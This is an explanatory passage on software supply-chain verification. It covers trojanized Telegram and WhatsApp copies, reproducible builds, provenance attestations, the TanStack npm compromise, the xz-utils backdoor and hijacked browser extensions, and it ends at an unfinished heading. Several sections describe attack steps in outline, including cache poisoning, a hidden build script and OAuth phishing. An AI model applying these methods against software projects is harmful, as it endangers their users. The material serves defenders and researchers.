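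Modified messaging apps are harder to judge. Kaspersky's *Spyware messengers on Google Play* notes that Telegram encourages other developers to make alternative versions, while WhatsApp disapproves of them. A legitimate Telegram fork may therefore share most of its code with the official app, have a different signature and contain a lot of new code, as do many trojanized copies. *Fake Telegram Apps Infect 60k Phones With Spyware* (Waddell, 2023) describes copies on Google Play that kept much of Telegram's code and added functions to steal messages and contacts.

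The manifest sometimes reveals the added code. The Siasat Daily's *New WhatsApp spy mod attacks Telegram users over 340K times in Oct* reports that Kaspersky found suspicious components in the manifest of a modified WhatsApp. These components started a spying module whenever the phone was switched on or charging. The app also offered real extra features, such as scheduled messages.

The manifest of an altered app may reveal little, as the Baohuo backdoor shows. Doctor Web's *Baohuo, the gray eminence* (2025) describes altered copies of Telegram X, one of Telegram's own Android apps, on more than 58,000 devices. The copies worked normally but gave the attackers control of the victim's account and could hide the attackers' devices from the list of active logins. According to The Hacker News' *uCreator Android Spyware Can Steal Telegram 2FA Passwords and Clone WeChat Accounts* (2026), the added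 code runs with the messenger's own identity and permissions. A messenger normally has access to contacts and the camera already, so the attackers may not need to request new permissions.

Some versions of Baohuo put the backdoor in the messenger's main DEX file. Others kept it in a separate file among the app's resources, or loaded it as a patch when the app started. A tool that compared only the main DEX file could miss most of the code added in the other versions. A certificate check would have been more useful, because one copy that the app store APKPure listed under the real developer's name had a signature that didn't match the genuine app's.

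Comparing the additions with one another can also help. In October 2026 a researcher called Ovi described uCreator, a spyware kit for rent that hides in working copies of Telegram. The Hacker News compared Ovi's analysis with Doctor Web's and found the same internal code name, the same control server and matching command names. These matches are strong evidence that Baohuo is the kit's Telegram component, but they don't show whether the kit's makers or a customer ran the campaign.

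Modified messengers remain a common source of infection. Triada, a trojan family that spreads through them, dominated the list of mobile malware in Kaspersky's *Mobile malware evolution in 2025*. The most common variant, Triada.fe, reached 9.84% of the Kaspersky users whose devices were attacked. That share had fallen to 2.18% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics*. Both percentages cover only these users, so they don't show what share of modified messengers is malicious.

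Even a complete comparison covers only the code in the file. Baohuo can get a download address for a new DEX file from its control server, so its operators can add functions that weren't in the copy when an examiner inspected it.

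## Rebuilding the file from its source: reproducible builds and provenance attestations

Comparing a copy with the original helps only if the original is clean. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the original was compromised. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes how attackers put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management program. About 18,000 organisations, including several US federal agencies, downloaded the updates. The files came from SolarWinds and carried its valid signature, so they would have passed checks of origin, name, signature and hash.

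The attackers had broken into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion. If someone had compiled the developers' own source code on a clean machine, the result would have lacked the malicious code and differed from the file SolarWinds released. Outsiders couldn't do this because SolarWinds didn't publish Orion's source code, but anyone can try it with an open-source program.

### How a rebuild works

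Suppose an examiner wants to know whether Heronpad's official installer really comes from Heronpad's public source code. The examiner has to:

1. find the exact commit from which the developers built this release;
2. find out which tools and libraries they used, in which versions, and which commands they ran;
3. run the same build on a machine that the developers don't control;
4. compare the new installer with the published one, usually by hash.

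If the hashes match, the published installer contains exactly what the source code produces, unless an attack affects both builds in the same way, for example through a compromised compiler that the developers and the examiner both use.

The Reproducible Builds project promotes this check. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. The build environment is the tools, their versions and the settings, and the project's *What's in a build environment?* advises publishers to supply a description of it with every binary.

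### Harmless differences and how to remove them

Reproducible Builds' *Variations in the build environment* lists 16 reasons why two honest builds of the same program can differ, including these:

| Cause | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The compiler writes in the date and time of the build | Use a fixed date taken from the source |
| Build path | The compiler records the folder it worked in | Record a relative path |
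| File order | A tool lists files in whatever order the disk returns them | Sort the list |
| Tool versions | A newer tool generates different code | Record the versions and install the same ones |
| User name | A build script copies in the name of the person who ran it | Leave it out |

A setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH keeps timestamps from differing between builds. It normally holds the date of the last change to the source. Build tools replace any later date with this one and leave earlier dates alone. Suppose Heronpad's source last changed on 3 March. An icon from January keeps its January date, while a file that the build creates in June is dated 3 March. A rebuild in August also dates that file 3 March, so the timestamps in the two builds match.

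Levsen (2026), a developer who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014, says in the talk *reproduce.debian.net* that the most common causes of differences between builds are "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps", followed by build paths. Levsen adds that there might be backdoors somewhere among the rest. Removing harmless differences helps because an examiner can't easily spot a malicious change among hundreds of innocent ones.

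### Debian's two tests

Debian has made more progress on reproducible builds than most projects. It runs two tests, and people often quote the results without saying which test they came from.

The older one is a stress test that builds packages under deliberately varied conditions to find out what can make the results differ. For trixie, Debian's 2025 release, on ordinary 64-bit PCs, Reproducible Builds reports that 36,427 source packages (96.9%) produced identical builds, 2.2% differed and 0.7% failed to build. But this test compares Debian's test builds with each other, not with the files that users download.

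The newer test tries to reproduce the files that Debian distributes. Debian's build machines record the tools and versions they use, and the test recreates that environment. In May 2026 Levsen reported matches for 95.6% of the trixie packages built for 64-bit PCs and 91.7% of those that run on any processor. For forky, the next release, the rates were 97.2% and 98.3%. Only 82.7% of trixie's security updates for 64-bit PCs matched, though only 15 source packages accounted for the mismatches. In a follow-up message, *Re* (2026), Gevers says that some people call the newer test "easy", but argues that it answers the question that matters to users.

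In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that Debian's software had begun blocking new packages that testers can't reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from the version that will become the forky release. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

Debian users can run a small program to check whether their installed packages are reproducible. In Levsen's example, it found that 60 of 2,268 weren't. Users still have to trust whoever did the rebuilding, so Levsen urged the audience to run their own rebuild servers rather than put all their trust in one person. If several independent groups get the same file, an attacker would have to compromise all of them to hide a change.

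### Reproducible but not verifiable

Most programming languages have a package registry that works differently from Debian. Developers build a package on their own computer or a rented one and upload the finished file, so the registry has no full record of how they made it.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a reproducible build from a verifiable one. A build is reproducible if people who already have the right source, environment and instructions get an identical file. It is verifiable if an outsider who starts with only the published file can find those things and rebuild a matching copy. If Heronpad's developers kept their build script on a private laptop, their builds might be reproducible but not verifiable, because outsiders couldn't get the script.

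The researchers tried to verify 34,005 packages from four registries: Crates.io for the Rust language, npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. When a package had no record of its commit, their tool looked for a tag with the right version number. If that failed, it searched for the version number in commits made around the upload date, and finally fell back on the last commit before the upload. It then ran the registry's standard build commands and graded the match on a scale with four levels:

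1. **Identical bytes.** The two files have the same hash.
2. **Identical contents.** The packages contain the same files, but the archives around them differ in details such as timestamps or file order.
3. **Identical code.** The packages differ only in material that the researchers consider non-executable, such as documentation or generated metadata.
4. **Equivalent behaviour.** The code differs, but analysis shows that it does the same thing. The researchers didn't test for this level, because such analysis can be incomplete or wrong.

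They counted a package as verified if it reached any of the first three levels. These are the results for packages without a provenance attestation, a signed build record that very few packages have:

| Registry | Completed rebuilds, of packages sampled | Verified, of completed rebuilds | Verified, of packages sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |
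| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |

The last column is the product of the first two. Even these figures leave out packages with no usable link to public source code, which make up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry.

When the tool built a package twice, the results were byte-identical at least 93% of the time in every registry. The hard part was finding the inputs used in the original build. For example, the developers of the Python package tidesurf had used Cython 3.2.3, a code generator, but hadn't recorded the version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and got different code. Solarin and colleagues analysed 134 packages that weren't byte-identical and identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a difference in tool or library versions. In another 38 cases, the automated release process had changed the source before building.

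A better rebuilding tool would probably verify more packages. On 600 packages, the researchers' tool verified 55% and Google's OSS Rebuild verified 26%, but 39% failed verification with both tools.

A failed match therefore means much less on npm than in Debian. Suppose that attackers have tampered with one build in 1,000, and that a rebuild never matches a tampered file. Of 100,000 completed npm rebuilds, all 100 tampered packages would fail to match, but so would about 47,000 honest ones, so only about 0.2% of the mismatches would be tampered packages. At Debian forky's 97.2% success rate, about 2,800 honest packages would fail, and the share would rise to 3.5%. In both ecosystems, a match is strong evidence that the build was not tampered with.

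### How much difference to forgive

An examiner can reduce the false alarms by accepting files that are nearly the same. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tested how much this helps by rebuilding 10,449 releases of popular packages written purely in Python, using two tools, Macaron and OSS Rebuild. They compared the *wheel*, the ready-to-install archive that most Python users download.

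| | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Byte-identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilt) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilt) |
| Source-equivalent | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Shown equivalent to the published wheel | 3,588 (60.2% of source-equivalent) | 4,374 (78.9% of source-equivalent) |

The rise from 15.4% to 60.2% looks larger than it is because the denominator changes. Equivalent wheels make up 50% of all rebuilt releases for Macaron and 74% for OSS Rebuild.

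A release was "source-equivalent" if the Python files in the published wheel matched those in the repository, apart from comments and formatting. If an attacker had added a password stealer to the Python code during the build, the release would probably have failed this test and been excluded from the last row. The 1,146 Macaron releases and 367 OSS Rebuild releases that were excluded therefore deserve at least as much attention as the rest. Many of the mismatches probably have innocent causes, such as files generated by the build, and the researchers don't treat them as evidence of malice.

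To compare the remaining wheels, Dietrich and White wrote a tool called daleq4py. It turns each wheel into a list of facts, such as the hash of a file or the name of the program that built the wheel. It then applies rules that remove or standardise some facts, and checks whether the two lists agree. One rule removes the name of the build program if that program is on a trusted list. Another treats a licence file as the same whether it is in the old standard folder or the new one. The tool records which rules it used, so a person can check the decision.

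Each rule of this kind also gives an attacker a possible hiding place. A wheel's METADATA file lists the other packages the wheel needs, and an installer normally fetches them automatically. If a rule ignored that whole file, an attacker could add a malicious package to the list without changing any code. Dietrich and White's tool still compares the list, after standardising details such as capital letters and quotation marks.

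The third level in Solarin and colleagues' scale is more worrying. The differences they tolerate include some in METADATA and in generated files called _version.py. These files normally contain little more than a version number, but they are Python code and can run when the package loads. Unless the comparison checks the changes inside them, an attacker could put a stealer there. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be too permissive, and they don't treat a match at this level as proof that the ignored differences are harmless.

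Dietrich and White consider the general worry "largely unjustified" for their tool, daleq4py, because they designed its rules to remove only information that can't affect what a package does. They checked this by reviewing the rules, not with a machine-checked proof. An attacker might also forge the labels that daleq4py uses internally, so the tool renames any lookalikes it finds in a package and issues a warning.

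Their better argument is that a rule requiring identical bytes would raise an alarm for more than 80% of the rebuilds, and engineers who see mostly false alarms stop reading them. An attacker could then hide among the ignored warnings. This is convincing, though the tool still left 2,372 source-equivalent Macaron releases and 1,167 OSS Rebuild releases for somebody to examine. The study also excluded packages with compiled parts, where malicious code is harder to find by reading. Because the rules are public, anyone, including an attacker, can search them for mistakes.

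### What a provenance attestation records

Rebuilding takes a lot of work, so some projects rely on a record made during the original build. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of which source and build system produced a file. It typically gives the file's hash, the repository, the commit and the automated workflow that ran.

How much the statement is worth depends on who could have forged it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades this. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

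- **Level 1:** a record exists, but it may be unsigned and is easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs the record. This protects against changes made after the build.
- **Level 3:** the service also prevents builds from affecting one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

Many projects sign their attestations through Sigstore, a free public service. According to Sigstore, the process works like this when an automated build does the signing:

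1. The build job creates a new pair of keys. It also gets an identity token from the build service, which identifies the workflow that is running.
2. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, which is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
3. The job signs and then discards the private key.
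4. Sigstore stores the signature, the certificate and the file's hash in Rekor, a public log that people can add to but not edit.

Nobody can steal the private key later, because it no longer exists. The log also lets a project discover signatures that it didn't make, but Sigstore's *Security model* warns that this requires someone to monitor the log.

Attestations are useful for exposing impostors, because someone who uploads a package under a name similar to Google's can't easily get an attestation that names Google's repository. But Solarin and colleagues found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

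Attestations help little with rebuilding packages. Among completed npm rebuilds, 73.2% of packages with attestations verified, compared with 52.9% of those without. The researchers also rebuilt the attested packages without using the attestations, and found that using them had raised the share of sampled packages that verified by at most 3.6 percentage points in any registry. On RubyGems, the share was slightly lower with them. The npm gap probably arises because projects that publish attestations have tidier build processes.

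The recorded commit can also be the wrong one even when nobody has attacked the project. Macaron tried to rebuild version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing tool, from the commit in its attestation, and got version 1.5.1. The attestation gave the commit that had started the release process, but a later commit had updated the version number.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. All the malicious versions had valid attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the attacker got them:

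1. The attacker forked TanStack's repository on GitHub and proposed a change. A badly configured workflow ran the fork's code with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different builds shared.
3. TanStack's real release workflow later loaded the poisoned cache, which let the attacker's code run inside it.
4. The code copied the workflow's identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish to npm.

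The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong. The attestations couldn't show that an attacker's code was also running in that workflow.

According to some reports, the packages had met SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project replied that npm's attestations reach only Level 2, and that a Level 3 service would have stopped the attack by keeping the cache and the signing identity out of the attacker's reach. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the Level 3 requirements do rule out both kinds of access. The project also concedes that the standard doesn't cover the workflow mistake that let the attacker in, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still get a valid attestation.

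Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so a simpler check for packages published by failed runs could have raised the alarm within minutes.

An independent rebuild on separate machines could also have exposed the attack, because it wouldn't have loaded the poisoned cache. The rebuilt packages would have lacked the malicious code, so they wouldn't have matched the published ones. But nearly half of completed npm rebuilds fail to match anyway, so the mismatch would have stood out only if earlier TanStack releases had reliably matched.

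Neither rebuilding nor an attestation helps if the malicious code is in the source. If Stiltpad's developer hid a password stealer in her public repository, every careful rebuild would reproduce it, and the attestation would correctly identify the commit that contained it. Adding such code requires a trusted position in the project, which the attacker behind the xz-utils backdoor spent years acquiring.

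## When the trusted maintainer is the attacker: the xz-utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs. Linux distributions use it to unpack software, and many other programs rely on its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone and unpaid, when a volunteer called Jia Tan began to help. In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published two official releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, that contained a backdoor. A downloaded copy would have matched the upstream release exactly, so comparing the two would not have revealed the backdoor.

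### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) reconstructs the takeover from public emails and commits. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, sent the project a small, harmless patch. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Jia Tan kept sending useful patches, and Collin accepted them.

In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, someone called Dennis Ens joined in. Collin apologised for the delays, mentioned long-term mental health problems and said the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens suggested handing part of the project to someone else, and Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet,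 even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the repository directly. Jia Tan's first release, in March 2023, seems to have been clean.

The technical preparations looked equally ordinary. In June 2023 a contributor using the name Hans Jansen submitted code that used *ifunc*, a feature that lets a library run a function while a program is still loading, normally to pick the fastest version of a calculation. The backdoor later depended on this feature. In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs with unusual input, to switch ifunc off when testing xz. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), a bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a recognised maintainer of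 xz. Google's service was therefore also relying on the trust that Jia Tan had earned from Collin.

### Hiding a program among the test files

The attacker split the backdoor into two parts and put them in different places. It worked like this:

1. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added some compressed test files to the repository. Two of them contained the backdoor in scrambled form. Compression programs need odd and damaged files for testing, and the project's notes had long explained that people had made many of them by hand, so there was no source code to check them against.
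2. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. GitHub automatically attaches a snapshot of the repository to each release, but Jia Tan also uploaded separately made source archives. These contained an altered build script, build-to-host.m4, which was not in the repository.
3. When a distribution built xz from one of these archives, the script checked whether it was running on 64-bit PC Linux as part of a Debian build or an RPM build, the kind Fedora uses. If so, it unscrambled the test files and added the result to liblzma.
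4. On the finished system, the SSH server, which lets administrators log in remotely, loaded liblzma. SSH doesn't use the library itself. Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified SSH to work with systemd, the program that starts background services, and systemd's library depended on liblzma.
5. The backdoor replaced a function that SSH uses to check login keys. Whoever held the attacker's private key could then send the server a command, and the server would run it without a login.

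Debian added 5.6.0 to its development version two days after the release. Jia Tan also emailed a Fedora packager to get it into Fedora 40. On 4 March Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, began reporting faults in the backdoor's code on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan published a fake fix, then quietly repaired the backdoor by replacing the two test files, claiming the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. systemd's developers had accepted a change that would have defeated the attack by stopping their library from loading liblzma, which may be why the attackers hurried. Hans Jansen returned on 25 March to ask Debian to upgrade.

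### Half a second

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that SSH logins on Debian's development version used a lot of processor time and that Valgrind reported errors (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). A login attempt that was bound to fail took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor, compared with 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoor spent much of the extra time searching the programs in memory for functions to replace.

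Freund first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package, then found the same code in the upstream archives. The backdoor was awkward to investigate because it stayed inactive under some debuggers and when Freund started the SSH server from a terminal in the usual way. Freund warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the release of 5.6.0, and published the findings the next day.

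The malicious versions had mostly reached test releases, such as Debian's development versions and the Fedora 40 beta. Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor.

Freund considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. A later commit review on Tukaani, the project's own site, found no sign that anyone had forged the commits' authorship. The attacker had apparently earned the account rather than bought or stolen it.

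### Running the earlier checks

| Check | Result for the malicious archives |
|---|---|
| Where the file came from | The project's official release page |
| Name | Genuine |
| Hash | Matches the one for upstream's archive |
| Signature | Valid, from a real maintainer's key |
| Rebuild from the same archive | Matches |
| Comparison with the public repository | Differs |

Robin Candau, who works on the Linux distribution Arch, demonstrated most of this in a 2026 talk, *Upstream package sources*. Arch's build instructions for xz 5.6.1 listed the archive's correct hashes and included Jia Tan's key among those allowed to sign it. In January 2026 Candau rebuilt Arch's infected package, and it passed the reproducibility check.

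The Arch example slightly overstates the case against rebuilding. The malicious script ran only in Debian and RPM builds, so the finished Arch package probably had no working backdoor for the rebuild to reproduce. But a faithful rebuild of Debian's package would have met the script's conditions and reproduced the backdoor.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

Separate archives have a legitimate purpose. Many older C projects use Autotools, a set of programs that generate long build scripts. Developers often run Autotools themselves and put the generated scripts in the archive, along with manuals and translations, so that others can build the program more easily. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on. Only 10 used the automatically generated archive. The researchers couldn't establish the exact origin of the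 code in another 9, and the rest used archives that developers had uploaded or distributed separately. The sample was small and preliminary, but it covered programs that would be especially useful to an attacker.

Comparing the release with the repository would have shown that build-to-host.m4 was missing from the repository. It would also have shown many harmless differences. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Kekäläinen, 2025) audits Debian's xz package and lists what a later, clean release adds to the repository's contents. Four of the added files alone contain almost 64,000 lines. The attacker had added or changed 28 lines in build-to-host.m4, a standard file that Autotools projects often include, and given them plausible comments.

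Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor this way. One small clue was the version number at the top of the script, which was 30 in the attacker's copy and 3 in the genuine file. Comparing the script with the same file in other packages would have exposed the number and the added lines, but few packagers would have thought to do that by hand. A program could do it routinely, at least for standard files.

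Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes comparing the finished programs instead. A distribution would build xz twice, once from upstream's archive and once from the repository, and compare the two resulting libraries. Generated manuals and scripts normally don't change the library, so they wouldn't affect the comparison.

Malka tried this on NixOS, a distribution that had shipped the malicious version. The two libraries were identical because the backdoor activated only in Debian or RPM builds, and NixOS uses neither build system. After Malka set a variable to imitate an RPM build, the library built from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one built from the repository was 210, and the backdoor's functions were visible in the larger one.

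The check therefore works only if it meets the attacker's conditions. Debian could have met them by running the check on its own build machines, and a distribution mainly cares about attacks that work on its own users. The method also requires a package that builds reproducibly, as xz did in all 17 NixOS snapshots that Malka tested from 2017 to 2023.

### Building straight from the repository

A distribution can avoid the comparison by ignoring uploaded archives. This would have stopped the backdoor as written, because the code that triggered it was never in the repository, as Collin (Larhzu online) confirms in *xz backdoor*. The project left the malicious test files in its history because they do nothing without that code.

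On 1 April 2024, three days after Freund published the findings, Vincent Bernat objected on a Debian mailing list that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the script there too. A reply in the same thread, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), suggests that this would have been riskier for the attacker, because more developers now build and test from the repository than from the archive.

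Both arguments have some merit. The attacker kept the script out of the repository, which suggests that putting it there seemed risky. But the attacker did commit the payload to the repository, without a proper explanation or any tests that used the new files, and nobody objected. Kekäläinen thinks the commit looked like ordinary sloppiness. Building from the repository would probably have made the attack harder to hide, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that anyone looked.

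A less disruptive option is to make the archives reproducible, so that anyone can generate one from the repository and compare hashes. The altered script in xz would have caused a mismatch. PostgreSQL, the database that Freund works on, does this. So does the download tool curl, whose maintainer explains in *Verified curl* (2024) that the debate about xz led the project to record the exact tools used to make each release. But this requires upstream to cooperate, and at xz the person making the archives was Jia Tan. A refusal would have looked suspicious only if most similar projects had already agreed to make their archives reproducible.

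### Keeping test files out of the build

Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, propose *phase isolation*, which lets each phase of a build use only the files it needs. One phase normally inspects the machine, another compiles the program and a third tests it. Compiling xz shouldn't require any of its test files, so the compile phase couldn't use them. This defence doesn't depend on where the script was.

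Their prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. It takes a list of phases and forbidden folders, runs each phase and checks access times to see which files it opened. The researchers configured it so that the compile phase must not touch xz's folder of test files, then built the compromised version. Foreman issued two warnings, which named the two files that held the backdoor.

The result is promising, but the test was easy because the researchers already knew where the payload was when they wrote the rule. The rule is reasonable, and somebody could have written it before the attack. But the researchers found that applying it to the phase that inspects the machine would cause dozens of false alarms, because that phase legitimately opens the test files. Foreman also reports violations only after they happen. The researchers plan to add a sandbox that would block them, and to generate the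 rules automatically, because large projects have too many to write by hand.

An attacker who expected phase isolation could move the payload to a folder that the compiler is allowed to read. Phase isolation would still remove a good hiding place, because a mysterious binary file is harder to explain among source code than among test data. It would also answer Bernat's objection, since it works equally well if the attacker puts the whole backdoor in the repository.

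### More reviewers and more support

Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require a second person to approve every change. At xz that person would presumably have been Collin, who did review some of the attacker's work. He reworked Hans Jansen's ifunc code before Jia Tan merged it. On 28 February 2024 a change with a subtle typo disabled a security feature in xz, and Collin is recorded as its committer. Cox thinks he probably missed the typo. A second reviewer would have had a better chance of questioning the unexplained test files, but would not have seen the altered script unless the review also covered the release archive. An attacker able to invent Kumar, Ens and Jansen could perhaps also have invented the second reviewer.

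Identity checks might have deterred Jia Tan. Debian already requires its package maintainers to have their keys signed by other maintainers who have met them and checked their identity documents. As with Android's developer checks, this approach has limits because attackers can use stolen identities and some honest developers need anonymity. Lins and colleagues add that an attacker could bribe or threaten someone into lending their real identity.

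Money and practical help would not have directly exposed the backdoor, but they might have made the takeover harder. Kumar and Ens succeeded because their complaints were partly true. Collin was overloaded and had nobody else to turn to. A paid maintainer would have more time to review changes and, as Lins and colleagues point out, would cost more to bribe. Still, Jia Tan did two years of competent work for free, and a project with a modest budget might also have welcomed that.

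### What had changed by 2026

Arch switched its xz package to the repository on the day Freund privately raised the alarm. In November 2024, Runge (2024) proposed that all of Arch's packages should preferably be built from repositories too. If packagers have to choose, the proposal recommends an unsigned snapshot of a public repository over a signed archive of unknown contents. By the time of Candau's talk, Arch had adopted similar guidelines. They allow exceptions because fetching a very large repository, such as the Linux kernel's, for every build may be impractical. They also create work for packagers. In the recording, *transparent sources for arch linux packages*, Candau mentions one package whose build script now also has to fetch about 15 other repositories.

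Debian had changed less. Kekäläinen reported in October 2025 that Debian had no system for checking whether the source archives it used came from upstream, and that its rules still didn't require packagers to use version control. About 93% of its source packages were in Debian's public repositories, but important ones such as Bash were not. A newer service, tag2upload, which helps keep the repositories and the published packages consistent, was becoming more popular but remained optional. Debian's 2026 rule against unreproducible packages helps protect against a compromised build machine, but it would not have blocked the xz backdoor.

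Malware scanning had not filled the gap either. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions for *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* and found that only one distribution, Wolfi, actively scanned its packages. Three of the researchers were affiliated with the company behind Wolfi, but their test results did not favor scanning. Most of the six open-source scanners they tried raised many false alarms and rarely found real malware.

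Phase isolation was still a prototype, but Google's OSS Rebuild had moved in a similar direction. The *fosdem 2026 package managers devroom schedule* (2025) lists a talk by Matthew Suozzo on OSS Rebuild's tools for recording a build's network traffic and system activity, partly in response to xz.

Collin published clean releases in May 2024 and opened a donation account in January 2025. XZ Utils still distributes a separate source archive that includes many generated files, among them a build-to-host.m4 that the program now uses.

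## Checking again after each update: browser extensions and game mods that turn malicious

XZ Utils became malicious with version 5.6.0, so anyone who examined it in 2023 would probably have found nothing wrong. Browser extensions can turn malicious with even less warning, because Chrome and Edge normally install new versions without telling the user.

An examiner's verdict applies to one version of a file, but a store uses the same page for every version of an extension. Suppose an extension that saves web pages to Heronpad has an average of 4.8 stars from 2,000 reviews. Its owner adds a password stealer in an update, and 50 victims each leave one star. The average falls only to 4.7, because nearly all the ratings are for older versions.

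### Buying an extension: The Great Suspender

The Great Suspender, an open-source Chrome extension with about two million users, saved memory by pausing inactive tabs. According to McConnell (2021), *Malware in open-source web extensions*, its creator, Dean Oemcke, gave up the project in June 2020 and transferred the GitHub repository and Chrome Web Store listing to a new maintainer, whom he did not identify. He mentioned a purchase in his announcement, which raised the question of why anyone would pay for a free extension.

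The new owner did nothing suspicious for a few months, then released version 7.1.8 in October. Shortly before that release, the owner had made small changes to the extension that seemed to justify a new permission to intercept web requests. Version 7.1.8 had no list of changes and didn't match the code on GitHub. It also downloaded and ran a script from a site whose name resembled that of Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring web traffic. People who visited the script's address directly got a harmless copy of the real tool, so investigators never established exactly what users' browsers had received. They suspected advertising fraud and feared password theft.

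The store page showed no sign of any of this. *The Great Suspender*, a case study by the open-source foundation CNCF, notes that even the privacy policy stayed the same.

About a month later, the owner released a version without the malicious script. Most users never got it, apparently because 7.1.8 had switched off automatic updates. Google forcibly removed the extension on 4 February 2021, about four months after the malicious release, and many people lost their paused tabs.

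McConnell, who helped raise the alarm, partly blames how people reacted. Those who discovered the problem typically complained, switched to a safe copy and left the discussion. New posts on GitHub then pushed their warnings out of sight.

### What the users are worth

In *Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?*, the journalist Krebs (2021) explains why such offers tempt developers. The company Infatica paid extension developers to include code that routed its customers' web traffic through users' browsers. It wanted extensions with at least 50,000 users and offered $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 active users. At those rates, an extension with 50,000 active users would earn $750 to $2,250 a month, and one with two million, $30,000 to $90,000.

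Actual payments may have been lower than these advertised rates. Hao Nguyen's extension, ModHeader, had more than 400,000 users, which would have meant $6,000 or more a month at the advertised rates, but he expected at least $1,500. He had maintained the extension for about ten years without finding a good way to make money from it. He tried Infatica's code but removed it after a few days because users left angry reviews.

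Nguyen's other project, a site that tracks extensions, listed more than 150,000 of them. More than 100,000 had been abandoned, or at least not updated in over two years. Many of their developers might welcome an offer to buy them, and a buyer gets the existing users along with the code.

### Taking over a developer's account: Cyberhaven

An attacker can also get those users without paying the developer. Cyberhaven, which sells software to stop companies' data from leaking, lost control of its own Chrome extension on 24 December 2024. Cyberhaven (2024) describes the attack:

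1. The attacker sent a phishing email to the extension's public support address.
2. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and unknowingly gave an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the company's Chrome Web Store account.
3. The attacker copied the clean extension, added malicious code and uploaded it as version 24.10.4.
4. Google's usual security review approved it, and browsers began installing it automatically.

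The employee's account had two-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but the attacker didn't need the password, and the employee saw no second login prompt. The new code collected Facebook access tokens, cookies and details of advertising accounts.

According to *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024), the malicious code was active for a little over 25 hours, from 1:32 UTC on 25 December to 2:50 UTC on 26 December. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it at 23:54 on the 25th and removed the malicious version from the store within an hour. Ting, the company's chief executive, doesn't explain why the code stayed active for about two more hours, but browsers that had already installed that version may have needed time to update.

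Neither statement gives the number of people who received the update. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) counts users, not confirmed victims, and Cyberhaven says the update reached only some of its customers. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that outside investigators found more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users, that the same campaign may have compromised.

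### Turning malicious after years: ShadyPanda

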